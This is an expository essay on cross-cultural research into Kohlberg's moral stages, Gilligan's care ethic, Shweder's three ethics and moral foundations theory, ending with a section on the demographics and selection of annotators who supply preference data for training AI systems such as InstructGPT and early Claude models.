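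Kohlberg had some reason to resist the charge. In a 1968 article he described telling boys in Taiwan a version of the Heinz story in which a man has to steal food for his starving wife. Boys at stage 2 said he should steal it because her funeral would be expensive. In a village of the Atayal, one of Taiwan's indigenous peoples, funerals cost less, and stage 2 boys said he should steal it because he needed his wife to cook for him. Despite their different customs, both groups reasoned from what the husband would lose if his wife died. Researchers needed many more interviews, including some with adults, to learn whether the higher stages were equally recognisable abroad.

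### Stages in 27 countries

John Snarey reviewed those interviews in 1985. By then, researchers had carried out about 45 studies of moral development in 27 countries. *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of "Ethical Discourse"* (Edwards, 1985) describes how the better studies adapted the method to local concerns, in some cases by writing new dilemmas.

| Place | Researchers | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
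| Kenya | Edwards, with a story by John Whiting | Daniel's brother paid for his schooling and has since been injured. Daniel can afford school fees for his own son or his brother's child, but not both. |
| Taiwan | Lee | A son must decide whether to testify in court that his father is a communist spy. |
| Papua New Guinea | Tietjen and Walker | Village elders have banned fishing after a death, and a man's family is hungry. |

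Daniel's story leaves more room for talk about relationships than Heinz's, because Daniel has to choose between people he owes something to, while Heinz has to choose between a life and a law. Edwards found that Kenyans of all ages and backgrounds took Daniel's story seriously, and some said it was a very hard question and asked for a minute to think.

Snarey found good support for Kohlberg's order of stages, since few people skipped a stage or fell back to an earlier one. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, also concluded that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, report that the first four stages appear in virtually all cultural groups. Researchers have found some principled reasoning, at stage 5 or above, in complex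 societies with extensive schooling, including India, Japan and Taiwan, but none of the tribal and village samples in Snarey's review showed it.

Two small studies provide a different kind of support. In Kokwet, a Kipsigis village in western Kenya, Sara Harkness interviewed six men whom their neighbours considered the most honest and who often helped to settle disputes. She also interviewed six men of similar wealth and education without that reputation. Tietjen and Walker compared leaders and other men in two villages in Papua New Guinea. In both studies, the leaders used more stage 3 reasoning and the other men more stage 2. Since the villagers had chosen the leaders, this is evidence that the step from stage 2 to stage 3 corresponds to something the villagers value. The studies provide no evidence about stage 4 or 5, because hardly anyone in these villages reasoned that way.

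The Kokwet answers also bear on Gilligan's complaint. In one dilemma, a father promises his son that the boy can buy a record player with his earnings, then asks for the money to repair his own radio. One ordinary villager said that breaking a promise is very bad and that this applies to everyone. A 75-year-old leader thought that the father had done nothing wrong, because his request would show whether the boy's heart was straight, but that he should let the boy keep his money next time. Edwards observes that the leaders paid more attention to the father's motives, the effect on the son and how their relationship might change. Lyons's coders would probably have counted much of that as care. So the leaders may have differed from the other villagers partly in showing a more developed form of care, which Kohlberg's scale could record only as stage 3.

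In 2007 John Gibbs, Snarey and two colleagues updated the review with 75 studies from 23 countries. These studies used a questionnaire that asks, without presenting dilemmas, why it matters to keep promises, help friends or save a life. The team again found the basic stages in the same general order, but they defended a more modest theory than Kohlberg's. Gibbs had argued since the 1970s that stages 5 and 6 are philosophical reflections on morality that depend on education and culture, not true developmental stages. He also counted both stages 3 and 4 as mature morality. In his version, a villager who reasons at stage 3 is already morally mature, and the universality claim no longer includes the stages that Simpson had most reason to doubt.

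### Answers that the manual could not place

Snarey also collected answers that earlier researchers had found difficult to score. He set aside those that were incomplete or that the interviewer had not followed up properly, and examined complete answers that did not match anything in Kohlberg's manual. Answers at stages 1 and 2 were rarely difficult to score in any culture. The difficult answers came from adults and fell between stages 3 and 4, or between 4 and 5. Typically, someone gave reasons that resembled the manual's examples for one stage but took a view of society that belonged to the next.

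Some of these answers came from Israeli kibbutzim, where people owned property in common. When kibbutz members defended an action by appealing to the good of the collective, coders at first guessed stage 4, because the answers sounded like a concern for maintaining the group. Snarey, Joseph Reimer and Kohlberg later decided that some were full stage 5 arguments. The speakers were describing a communal ideal of a just society, whereas the manual's examples of stage 5 emphasised individual rights.

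Other respondents, like Amy, declined to treat the problem as one man's choice between two options. Some village leaders in Papua New Guinea blamed the whole community for Heinz's theft, since someone should have helped him before it came to that. An Indian man in a study by Jyotsna Vasudev and Raymond Hummel said that wives and children all around him were dying for lack of money, and that stealing one drug would not change that. It is harder to attribute such answers to immaturity in respected village leaders than in an 11-year-old girl.

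These cases show scoring errors of the kind and in the direction that Gilligan alleged. They also show that researchers can correct such errors. Edwards argues that because Kohlberg's team derived the manual from actual answers, they could in principle expand it with answers from elsewhere, if they had enough answers and understood the speakers' language and customs. Moving the kibbutz answers to stage 5 broadened that stage without changing the order of the stages. Snarey and Samuelson go further, saying that research with non-Western groups and American minorities has found a range of genuine ethical principles beyond those in Kohlberg's theory and manual.

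Edwards thought that people in many non-Western societies might understand obligations to kin in more sophisticated ways than Americans. Kohlberg's interview would rarely have revealed this, because its American dilemmas gave them little occasion to discuss such obligations. She also mentioned that the upper stages were unevenly distributed between social classes within Western countries, so the scale had limits there too.

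### Duties, gods and spirits

Snarey started from Kohlberg's dilemmas and looked for what they had missed, whereas the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues started from local rules. For *Culture and moral development* (1987), Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13 in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in eastern India, and in Hyde Park, the university neighbourhood of Chicago. They spoke to both Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, and to Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park.

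The researchers asked about 39 short cases of people breaking a rule, some of which made sense only locally. In one, a widow eats fish; in another, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. People in Hyde Park saw little or nothing wrong in these acts. Brahmans in Bhubaneswar considered the son's behaviour one of the most serious offences on the list. They also tended to think that such rules were binding everywhere and that a community could not choose to change them.

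Shweder's team later went back to the explanations that people in Bhubaneswar had given and sorted them into three groups, or ethics:

- The ethic of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice for individuals.
- The ethic of community concerns people's duties and roles, and their dependence on one another. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development* includes hierarchy here as well.
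- The ethic of divinity concerns what is sacred or pure, and the natural order.

Kohlberg's upper stages belong mostly to autonomy. Gilligan's care orientation doesn't fit neatly into any one of the three, since it includes a concern about harm, as autonomy does, and a concern about relationships, as community does. Divinity has no counterpart in either theory.

Elliot Turiel, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, replied in 1987 with Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig that much of this contrast came from different beliefs about facts. Hindus in Bhubaneswar thought that a widow who ate fish would offend her husband's spirit, and that the son's haircut and meal could keep his father's soul from salvation. Anyone who believed that would have reason to think the son was hurting someone, even if avoiding harm was their only moral principle. An American who sees no harm in a haircut may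 therefore hold the same principle and disagree only about what happens after death.

The reply is strong where people explain an offence by the injury it causes. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, reviews evidence that people's moral judgments depend on how they understand the relevant facts. A researcher can test the reply directly by asking people to suppose the facts were different. If a Brahman still condemns the haircut when told to imagine that the father's soul is safe, factual belief cannot fully explain the judgment.

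In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias wrote stories about offensive acts that seemed to harm nobody. In one, a woman cuts up an old flag and uses it to clean her toilet. They gave the stories to 360 children and adults in Brazil and the United States, half from richer and half from poorer backgrounds. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought the acts were morally wrong, and how much a story bothered them predicted their judgments better than whether they thought the act was harmful.

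The gap between social classes was larger than the gap between the two countries. A researcher could therefore have found the missing kind of judgment by interviewing poorer Americans. The study also weakens Turiel's explanation. However, some people claimed that a supposedly harmless act had a victim, and it is hard to be sure that the others saw no victim.

### Is helping a friend a duty or a choice?

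In 1992 Joan Miller, one of Shweder's co-authors, and David Bersoff studied a contrast closer to Gilligan's subject. They gave Indians and Americans dilemmas in which helping someone required an injustice. In one, Ben is carrying the rings to his best friend's wedding when his wallet is stolen. He can arrive in time only if he takes a train ticket from a stranger's coat. Most Indians gave priority to the friend and most Americans to the stranger's property.

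Different beliefs about spirits cannot explain this result, because the researchers stated the facts of Ben's situation and everyone could accept them. Participants may still have disagreed about how much a late wedding would hurt the friend. But they also seem to have weighed the same considerations differently, which is closer to a difference in moral orientation.

In another study, published in 1998, Miller and Bersoff varied how much people in their stories liked the person who needed help. Americans thought people had less moral responsibility to help a brother or colleague they disliked, whereas liking made little difference to Indians' judgments. Miller concluded that for many Americans, concern for others involves a personal commitment they take on freely, while for many Indians it is a duty that comes with being someone's brother or friend.

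A person who helps a disliked brother because he is a brother is sustaining a relationship, as in Gilligan's care orientation, but may be thinking more about his own role than about either person's needs. Lyons's scheme would be awkward to use here because it classifies the welfare of others as care and the duties of a role as justice. Coders would have to put an Indian answer that treated the two as the same under both headings, or lose part of its meaning.

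### Disagreement within a culture

Turiel developed a broader objection to Shweder's approach in *The Culture of Morality* (2002). He argued that people take part in their culture and also examine it critically, and that others often mistake their discontent with unfair traditions for a lack of commitment to the community. If so, researchers who summarise a society by its dominant rules may record the views of the people who benefit from those rules.

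Wainryb and Turiel studied the Druze, a traditional, patriarchal community in northern Israel. They described family disagreements to men, women and girls. When a husband objected to something his wife wanted to do, participants of both sexes thought she should give way, citing duties and roles. When a wife objected to her husband's plans, the same participants thought she should not interfere, because he was entitled to make his own choices. They reasoned about both duty and personal freedom, but granted the freedom mainly to men.

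The women and girls also said that a husband might divorce a disobedient wife, throw her out of the house or hurt her. They considered some of the restrictions they faced unfair. A researcher who only counted how many women said wives should obey would report wide agreement on an ethic of duty, although some of the women may have obeyed out of fear.

Jensen found a similar division along religious lines when she interviewed 80 people aged 35 to 55 in India and the United States. In both countries, religiously orthodox people reasoned more in terms of divinity and progressive people more in terms of autonomy, though progressive Americans tended more towards extreme individualism than progressive Indians did. A researcher who interviewed only progressives in each country could easily conclude that the ethic of divinity hardly exists, despite having an international sample.

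### Gilligan's own sample

Gilligan's samples were small and North American, and after the abortion study they were mostly well educated. Critics therefore applied her own argument to her theory, which could also have missed a moral orientation because her samples left out a group.

The anthropologist Carol Stack offered some evidence that this had happened. She studied Black Americans who had moved to northern cities and later returned to the rural South. One of her dilemmas concerned Clyde, an unmarried man with a part-time job in Washington, whose sisters want him to go home and look after their sick parents. According to Larrabee, men and women both paid close attention to circumstances, and their shared way of reasoning was similar but not identical to Gilligan's care orientation.

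Stack thought the sexes reasoned alike partly because they had a similar experience of class. Black men and women in these communities had comparable work and pay, whereas Gilligan's account relied on a contrast between men's and women's lives that was more typical of the white middle class. Stack's study was not designed to estimate an average sex difference, and findings from one set of communities cannot show that care is unrelated to sex elsewhere. But they do make it unsafe to describe care as women's response to experiences all women share.

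The psychologist Zella Luria objected that readers of Gilligan's 1982 book could not tell exactly how Gilligan had chosen her participants or classified what they said. Luria also thought that groups recruited in such different ways could not support general statements about women and men. These are fair criticisms of claims about how common care reasoning is, but they have less force against the claim that it exists.

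John Broughton accused both Gilligan and Kohlberg of dividing the mind too neatly in two. He found men in Gilligan's interviews who expressed care and women who reasoned about rights, and Jaffee and Hyde's later meta-analysis supports him on this overlap between the sexes. His objection also applies to coding, since a coder who must classify every answer as justice or care will find a good deal of both in Bhubaneswar, even if some answers fit neither category.

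### A theory with five categories

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the term WEIRD for the people psychologists mostly study, who come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. According to a survey they cited, 96 per cent of the participants in studies in several leading journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12 per cent of the world's population. A person in those countries was therefore about 176 times as likely to appear in a study as someone elsewhere. They also found that WEIRD people often give unusual results, on tasks ranging from visual illusions to sharing money, which makes them a particularly poor basis for conclusions about everyone.

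Haidt had already begun to build a broader theory, moral foundations theory, with Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham. Starting from Shweder's three ethics and research on evolution, they proposed that people everywhere are prepared to learn five kinds of moral concern. Care and fairness correspond roughly to Shweder's ethic of autonomy; loyalty and authority to community; and purity to divinity. Care, the orientation Gilligan had described, thus became a separate category, although the theory's questionnaire measures how much people value care and not how maturely they reason about it.

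The categories came from a wide range of societies, but the people whose answers were used to test the questionnaire did not. In its 30 scored questions, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and how much they agree with moral statements. Graham and colleagues validated it in 2011 using answers from about 34,000 visitors to a research website. Many were American, and all had chosen to answer questions about morality.

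Later tests abroad gave mixed results. In 2019 Burak Doğruyol, Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yilmaz analysed the short version in 30 societies and found that a model with five foundations worked in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, though some questions were better indicators in one group than in the other. The following year, Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier found that the five-part structure fit poorly across 27 countries. The two findings may be compatible, because Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large blocs, and pooling countries can hide the ones where the structure fails. Both studies cast doubt on comparisons of average scores, because the scale lacks full measurement invariance.

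The problem again appeared within a single country. Don Davis and colleagues reported in the title of a 2016 paper that the theory's main political finding "does not replicate well in Black samples". That finding is that conservatives place more weight than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity. The link was weaker among Black Americans than among white Americans, perhaps because many religious and traditional people do not think of themselves as conservative.

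### Splitting fairness in two

Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and others published a new version of the questionnaire in 2023, using data from 25 populations. Their largest study had 3,902 participants from 19 of those populations, including Egypt, Japan, Kenya, Peru and Saudi Arabia. The new version keeps care, loyalty, authority and purity but replaces fairness with two foundations, equality (everyone should get similar shares) and proportionality (people should get the shares they have earned).

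A small example shows what a single fairness score can hide. Suppose two people rate each idea from 1 to 5.

| | Equality | Proportionality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Second person | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Two people can disagree completely about who should get what and still have the same average score. The old questionnaire had a different flaw, because some of its fairness questions leaned towards equality. One asked whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money and poor children nothing. Someone who understood fairness differently would have disagreed, and would have seemed to care less about it than someone who favoured equality.

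The new foundation grew out of earlier criticism as well as the international samples. Haidt had changed his mind about fairness some years before, partly because American conservatives told him that his account left out their own idea of it. The broader data then showed that the distinction was useful in many other places. Atari and colleagues also found that the connections between the foundations, and which foundations were central, varied from one population to another, so people who share the same concerns may not organise them in the same way.

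Neither theory had to be replaced when researchers studied other cultures and classes. Kohlberg's first four stages appeared nearly everywhere, and four of the five moral foundations survived the revision. Researchers made additions mainly when they asked about something new, as Shweder did with the widow's fish, or went back to answers that did not fit the theory, as Snarey did with the kibbutz interviews. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin observe that most work on culture and morality has focused on finding and testing universal principles. Researchers who take only that approach can ask people in 30 countries the same questions and still learn little about what the questions omit.

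Even the 2023 samples included only people in each country who could read and answer a questionnaire online, which would have excluded men like the four Kokwet leaders who had never been to school.

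## Whether a missing orientation undermines the ranking of stages

Kohlberg always used philosophical arguments, drawing on Kant and Rawls, as well as interviews to show that his higher stages were better. Whether those arguments are sound doesn't depend on whom he interviewed, so a defender could admit that Kohlberg left out girls and villagers and still hold that moral reasoning culminates in justice.

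### Kohlberg's argument from "is" to "ought"

Kohlberg published the argument in a 1971 essay, "From Is to Ought". In its subtitle he offered to show how to commit the "naturalistic fallacy" and get away with it. The fallacy is, roughly, to treat facts about how people live as if they settled how people ought to live. According to the psychologist Daniel Lapsley, Kohlberg was deeply affected by the Holocaust and thought the social science of his day gave people no way to argue against genocidal ideologies.

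Crysdale (1987) follows the argument in detail in *From “Is” to “Ought”*. Kohlberg began by accusing relativists of committing the fallacy themselves, because they inferred that no principle could decide between cultures' values from the fact that those values differ. His example was the American Anthropological Association, which had denied that any principle holds universally but then treated tolerance as a universal principle by asking everyone to tolerate other people's values.

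His own case for the ranking went roughly like this:

1. Moral judgments have a distinctive form. They are prescriptive, meaning that they tell people what they ought to do, and universalizable, meaning that they apply to anyone in the same situation.
2. Judgments at each stage have this form more fully than those at the stage before, and only judgments at stage 6 have it completely.
3. Later stages are therefore more moral, in this formal sense.
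4. Only justice can serve as a fully universal and prescriptive principle, because it tells people how to decide between competing claims.
5. The highest stage must therefore be a morality of justice.

Kohlberg tested whether a decision was just by asking whether everyone affected could accept it without knowing which person in the situation they would be.

Kohlberg then connected the argument to psychology. Developmental psychologists say that thinking has advanced when people draw distinctions they used to miss and combine their ideas more consistently. When someone learns to separate what is right from what an authority commands, she draws a new distinction, and her judgment also becomes more prescriptive. Learning to apply one standard to friends and strangers makes a person's judgment more consistent and more universal. Kohlberg thought that people move to a later stage for much the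 same reason that they should prefer it, so the psychological and moral orders support each other. But he denied that anyone could deduce "ought" from "is", and he later said that data could complement a philosophical claim but not prove it.

The philosopher William Alston objected that a judgment based on racial destiny can be just as prescriptive as one based on justice. Kohlberg answered that nobody, at least in his team's research, held racial destiny as a universal, prescriptive principle. He added that no philosopher had shown that any principle other than justice would do. Crysdale replies that Kohlberg ignored, among others, Christian philosophers who put love at the centre of morality. She also thinks that people at every stage regard their judgments as binding on everyone in their social world, so a stage 4 believer in law, for example, does not see the law as optional.

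The step from the form of moral judgment to justice is also partly a matter of definition. Kohlberg defined principles of justice as principles for deciding between people's competing claims. If every moral problem is a conflict of claims, the best moral principle will be a principle of justice. Gilligan objected to the assumption that every moral problem is such a conflict.

### Why Kohlberg's choice of participants matters

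Rejecting the ranking because Kohlberg interviewed boys seems to commit the genetic fallacy, which confuses a theory's origin with its truth. A philosopher could also accept that many women frame moral problems in terms of care but think that justice is a better frame. In a 1987 essay that Larrabee reprints, Owen Flanagan and Kathryn Jackson similarly say that findings about how people conceive of morality do not directly show how it is best conceived.

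The charge would succeed if Kohlberg had offered only a philosophical argument, but he also offered his interviews as evidence, and their value depends on how he conducted them. He acknowledged starting from the idea that people develop towards morality as Western moral philosophers have conceived it. He then wrote dilemmas about conflicting claims, put them to boys, and helped write a manual that gives higher scores to arguments about law and rights. Even if mature care reasoning exists, this method would probably have shown concern for relationships giving way to concern for law.

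Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. Let H be the claim that care has no mature form of its own, so that people who develop morally move beyond it. Let E be the finding that people move from stage 3 to stage 4. Then:

odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

A well-replicated finding can provide almost no support for a claim, as some invented figures show. Suppose someone starts with even odds on H, and E has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if H is true. If the method would produce E 85 per cent of the time even when H is false, observing E raises the odds only to 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and the probability of H from 50 to 51 per cent. In a study that gave people a real chance to show mature care, E might appear only 30 per cent of the time when H is false. Observing E would then raise the odds to 3 and the probability to 75 per cent.

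The choice of participants also affects the philosophical argument. Kohlberg told Alston that nobody in his studies held racial destiny as a principle and that no philosopher had proposed a satisfactory alternative to justice. Failing to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists if the search was narrow. Linda Nicholson, another contributor to Larrabee's collection, points out that the moral philosophers usually taught in Britain and America, from Plato to Mill, were men too. She warns against explaining their outlook by sex alone, since class and historical circumstances also influenced their thinking.

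### How care might relate to justice

In his replies to Gilligan, Kohlberg accepted that friendship and family life raise moral questions in a broad sense, but still described many care judgments as personal rather than moral in the formal sense. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a similar distinction. As Meehan (1995) explains in *Feminists Read Habermas*, he separates norms, which people can justify to one another by argument, from values, which are too bound up with a person's identity to be justified that way. Habermas also cited Kohlberg's cross-cultural studies to support his case for universal moral norms.

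The best reason for drawing this line is that people who disagree about how to live still have to share a society. They may never agree about how close a grown son should be to his parents, but they can look for rules they could all accept. If morality included every question about good relationships, they would have to give up on agreement or impose one way of life on everyone.

Unlike Kohlberg, Habermas thinks that nobody can establish valid norms by reasoning on their own. People have to argue about them in public, and later arguments may overturn what they decide. This ought to help someone whose way of reasoning a theory has left out, because she can object. But the other participants may dismiss her objection if they have already classified her concern as a private value.

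In an essay that Larrabee reprints, the philosopher Lawrence Blum argues that defining morality to exclude care gives nobody a reason to accept the definition. He also points out that Kohlberg defended several incompatible views of care, treating it at different times as merely personal, as moral but inferior because it lacks a universal principle, and as merging with justice at the highest stage. The line between norms and values also doesn't fit ordinary judgments very well. Most people would say that a father who ignores his frightened child does wrong, not that he is just living differently.

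The sociologist Gertrud Nunner-Winkler, in another chapter of Larrabee's collection, treats care as part of morality but denies that it needs a separate foundation. She uses Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty forbids something, such as killing or cheating, and everyone can obey it all the time. An imperfect duty, such as charity, requires people to do good but doesn't specify how much, when or for whom. One woman in Gilligan's research wondered whether it was right to buy shoes when she already had a pair and other people had none. The duty of charity doesn't determine an exact answer, so she has to use her judgment.

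According to Nunner-Winkler, care reasoning takes circumstances into account because imperfect duties require it, and justice reasoning must do the same whenever duties conflict. A principle can include many details and still be universal if it applies to everyone in those circumstances. In the Heinz dilemma, a perfect duty not to steal conflicts with an imperfect duty to save a life. Kant would have forbidden the theft, but Kohlberg required it, even to save a stranger, which Nunner-Winkler calls, with some irony, a "radical female position". She adds that an unlimited duty to save lives would permit people to rob banks for starving children abroad. She assumes Kohlberg did not want that, in which case he relied on circumstances more than he admitted.

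This is a serious challenge to any contrast between abstract justice and contextual care, but it is less convincing as an account of everything Gilligan meant by care. Nunner-Winkler sets aside much of the abortion study, with some reason, as being about the good life rather than morality. One woman was torn between becoming a college president and staying at home, making pottery and having children, which is not obviously a moral conflict. But another wanted to leave her lover while hurting him as little as possible, and how she ought to treat him is a moral question.

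Blum goes further and argues that principles presuppose care. Two adults in a park may both believe in protecting children from harm, but only one may notice that a game is getting too rough. A father whose daughter has hit her younger brother has to know whether punishing her would confirm her recent complaint that he favours the boy. He cannot learn this from the principle "protect your children from harm". Blum thinks that such knowledge requires care for particular people, and that the capacity for it is therefore moral. An impartialist could reply that noticing is only a skill, and that a bully may also notice which child is weakest. But people often blame parents for failing to notice, which suggests that they regard noticing as more than a skill.

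Flanagan and Jackson doubt that anyone has to choose between the orientations. Moral deliberation takes time, so a person can consider both kinds of reason, whereas someone looking at an ambiguous picture cannot see a vase and two faces at the same moment. Heinz should steal the drug both because the patient is his wife and because any human life matters more than a druggist's extra profit. Some problems may still suit one orientation better. A mother could regard every kindness to her children as something she owes them, but a family that thought this way might be worse off.

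Flanagan and Jackson think neither orientation provides a single scale of moral development. Courage belongs to neither, and people can be good in different ways. One person may be scrupulously fair but a poor friend, while another is devoted to her friends but careless about fairness, and it is hard to see how one scale could rank them. Flanagan and Jackson admit that considering a problem from both orientations can make it harder to decide, so a person who recognises both kinds of reason may still need a way to choose between them.

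Kohlberg asks people to test a decision from everyone's position. In *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, the philosopher Seyla Benhabib uses this standard to criticise his theory. She distinguishes the generalised other, seen only as someone with the same rights as everyone else, from the concrete other, who has a particular history, needs and feelings. Someone who knows only that Heinz's wife has a right to life cannot really take her position. She may be exhausted by her illness and no longer want treatment, or afraid of being alone if Heinz goes to jail.

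Nancy Fraser understands Benhabib to argue that a theory like Kohlberg's can meet its own standard only if people reason in dialogue instead of alone, and consider concrete others instead of generalised ones. Fraser was not fully persuaded by how Benhabib connected these ideas. The approach is also difficult in practice, since a legislator cannot get to know millions of people. Benhabib thinks people need to know more about one another before they can judge impartially, but she does not want to replace impartiality with care.

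### Two medical students who did not report drinking

Gilligan's 1987 chapter includes a case that can test these positions. Two medical students each knew that someone had broken their school's rules against drinking, and neither reported it. One described his decision as mercy, since the offender had shown enough remorse, and also questioned whether the school had a right to prohibit drinking. The other thought that reporting the offender, a proctor responsible for supervising students, would end their relationship and, with it, a chance to help him. This student also wondered whether the proctor saw his drinking as a problem.

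Both students did the same thing, but their reasons would lead them in different directions if the facts changed.

| Change in the facts | Reasoning from mercy | Reasoning from care |
|---|---|---|
| The drinker is not sorry | The main reason for leniency disappears | He may still need help, and may still accept it |
| He is sorry but cannot stop drinking | Remorse may excuse him again, at least for a while | Keeping quiet is not enough, and someone has to help him |
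| A report would get him treatment | This does not affect how much leniency he deserves | This is a strong reason to report him |

A defender of impartial morality could write a principle for the second student: do not report someone with a drinking problem if reporting them would make them less likely to get help. The principle is universal and gives the care answer in all three rows. But it is not a principle of justice in Kohlberg's sense, because it does not decide between competing claims. The proctor has not claimed anything, and may not think he has a problem. Nunner-Winkler could call the principle an application of the imperfect duty to help others, and that is probably the best impartialist account of the case.

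The student would still have to find out why the proctor drinks and whether he would listen to a friend. Blum would say that this takes attention to the proctor in particular. Blum also argues that a friend who helps only out of principle fails to express concern for the other person, which is part of what friendship requires. An impartial principle can therefore endorse the student's decision, but no principle of justice seems to lead to it without leaving something out.

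The care answer can also leave out the other students who depend on the proctor, some of whom may have been punished for the same offence. Someone who asks about fairness will think of them almost at once, while someone trying to preserve a relationship with the proctor may not. Since each frame can leave out something the other includes, the case is hard to fit into a single ranking with justice above care.

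### The subordination objection

Larrabee describes feminist critics with a different worry, that Gilligan's emphasis on care would lend support to the "womanly virtues" that had traditionally kept women in the private sphere. If girls grow up to admire the unpaid work that women do, a society that relies on that work benefits. Puka's suggestion that Gilligan's levels are ways of coping with domination adds to the worry.

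Women's subordination cannot by itself refute an ethic of care, any more than Kohlberg's all-male sample can by itself refute a theory of justice. People who had to pay close attention to those with power over them may have learned something true about how to respond to need. But they may also have learned to neglect themselves, so the ethic's origin is a good reason to examine it. Gilligan's third level provides one check on self-neglect, because a woman at that level must count harm to herself. Flanagan and Jackson think the theory still lacks a careful account of corrupt care, such as care that involves coercion or helps someone pursue a bad end.

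They also cite the philosopher Annette Baier, whose argument suggests that leaving care out of morality may harm carers as well. A just society can last beyond one generation only if someone loves and raises its children, and Baier says that Rawls's theory takes this for granted. She thinks a decent morality should recognise what its own stability depends on. A theory that treats care as less than fully moral relies on carers' work without crediting them.

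Gilligan later answered the objection in terms of patriarchy, an order that divides human qualities into masculine and feminine and values the masculine ones more highly. She argued that care is a feminine ethic within patriarchy, where people expect good women to be selfless, but a human ethic in a democracy, where everyone has an equal voice. This answer makes clear that she did not mean to endorse women's traditional role, and it fits the finding that men and women differ only modestly in how much they use care reasoning. But a woman in an unequal marriage would still need something like the third-level test to judge whether her devotion to her husband is admirable or merely convenient for him.

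### False, unsupported or limited to justice

To show that Kohlberg's ranking is false, a critic needs an answer that it places too low. The best candidates come from Gilligan's third level, such as the answer of the woman who wanted to leave her lover considerately. Scoring her at stage 3 would probably be a mistake, but that does not show that her reasoning was better than stage 5 reasoning, or that care could replace law among strangers.

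A critic needs less evidence to show that the ranking is unsupported than to show that it is false. As a ranking of all moral reasoning, it rests on interviews that could hardly have revealed mature care and on an argument that treats moral problems as conflicts of claims. Someone might still show, using questions that let people display mature care, that justice reasoning deals better even with the problems care reasoners raise. The proctor case makes this seem unlikely, but it is only one case.

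The ranking may also be true only within justice reasoning, and Kohlberg's renaming of his test roughly limited it to that. The longitudinal and sorting studies support the order up to stage 4, while the case for the higher stages is mostly philosophical. For this narrower claim, the defence that an argument's truth does not depend on its origin works much better. People deciding between competing claims have good reason to prefer a rule they could all accept without knowing which claim would be their own, and that reason does not depend on whom Kohlberg interviewed.

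## Whose judgments AI systems learn from, and what they are shown

Kohlberg could appeal to philosophical arguments, but developers who train an AI system on people's choices usually have none, because those choices determine which responses count as better.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how developers make preference data. An annotator reads a user's request and two or more responses from a model, then picks the better one or ranks them all. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. They then train the AI system to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Some developers now skip the reward model and train the system directly on the choices. Either way, developers have to choose the annotators and the responses they see, much as Kohlberg had to choose whom to interview and which dilemmas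 to use.

### The annotators

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper describing their annotators in some detail. OpenAI's annotators worked on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's worked on research that led to its Claude models. Most of the figures below come from Chalkidis, but the number of Anthropic annotators comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026).

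| | OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Anthropic (early data) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 115, of whom 28 made most of the comparisons |
| Location | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% United States | All in the United States |
| Sex | About half men and half women | About half men and half women |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree | Over 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree |

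Unlike Kohlberg, both companies included about as many women as men. But the annotators were mostly young and well educated, and 68 per cent of Anthropic's were white. The work was also unevenly divided. If 28 people made more than half of Anthropic's roughly 169,000 comparisons, they averaged over 3,000 each, so a few people's habits of judgment could have had a large effect.

OpenAI selected its annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which responses were better. Like a clearer scoring manual, this selection makes judgments more consistent, but it also screens out some people who would have judged differently. Anthropic did not select annotators for agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

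*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the managers and clients with authority over annotators, rather than the annotators themselves, often decide which values matter most. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness first when making the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two responses differently depending on the instructions. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of a specific group and not human values in general.

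Recruiting far more people does not necessarily make a sample representative of the public. The open project OpenAssistant drew on more than 13,000 volunteers, but Zhang and colleagues consider its annotators unrepresentative, and most of its data are in English and Spanish.

Outsiders now know much less about who annotates for the major companies. Chalkidis examined documents published up to August 2025 on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever described their methods well, and only for early models. OpenAI's documents on GPT-4 and its successors add nothing about how it chose annotators, while Anthropic's later ones say little more than that it works with several data companies. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, summarise the finding by saying that the major developers almost stopped reporting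 annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Meta did explain in 2023 how it tested the people who worked on Llama 2, but not how many there were or where they came from.

Chalkidis suggests that companies may want to protect trade secrets, or may have become more interested in other capabilities. Companies also increasingly use feedback from AI models, which judge responses by written principles. This gives the people who write the principles more influence and annotators less. Gilligan could criticise Kohlberg's sample because he had described it, but without published figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether today's annotators resemble those of 2022.

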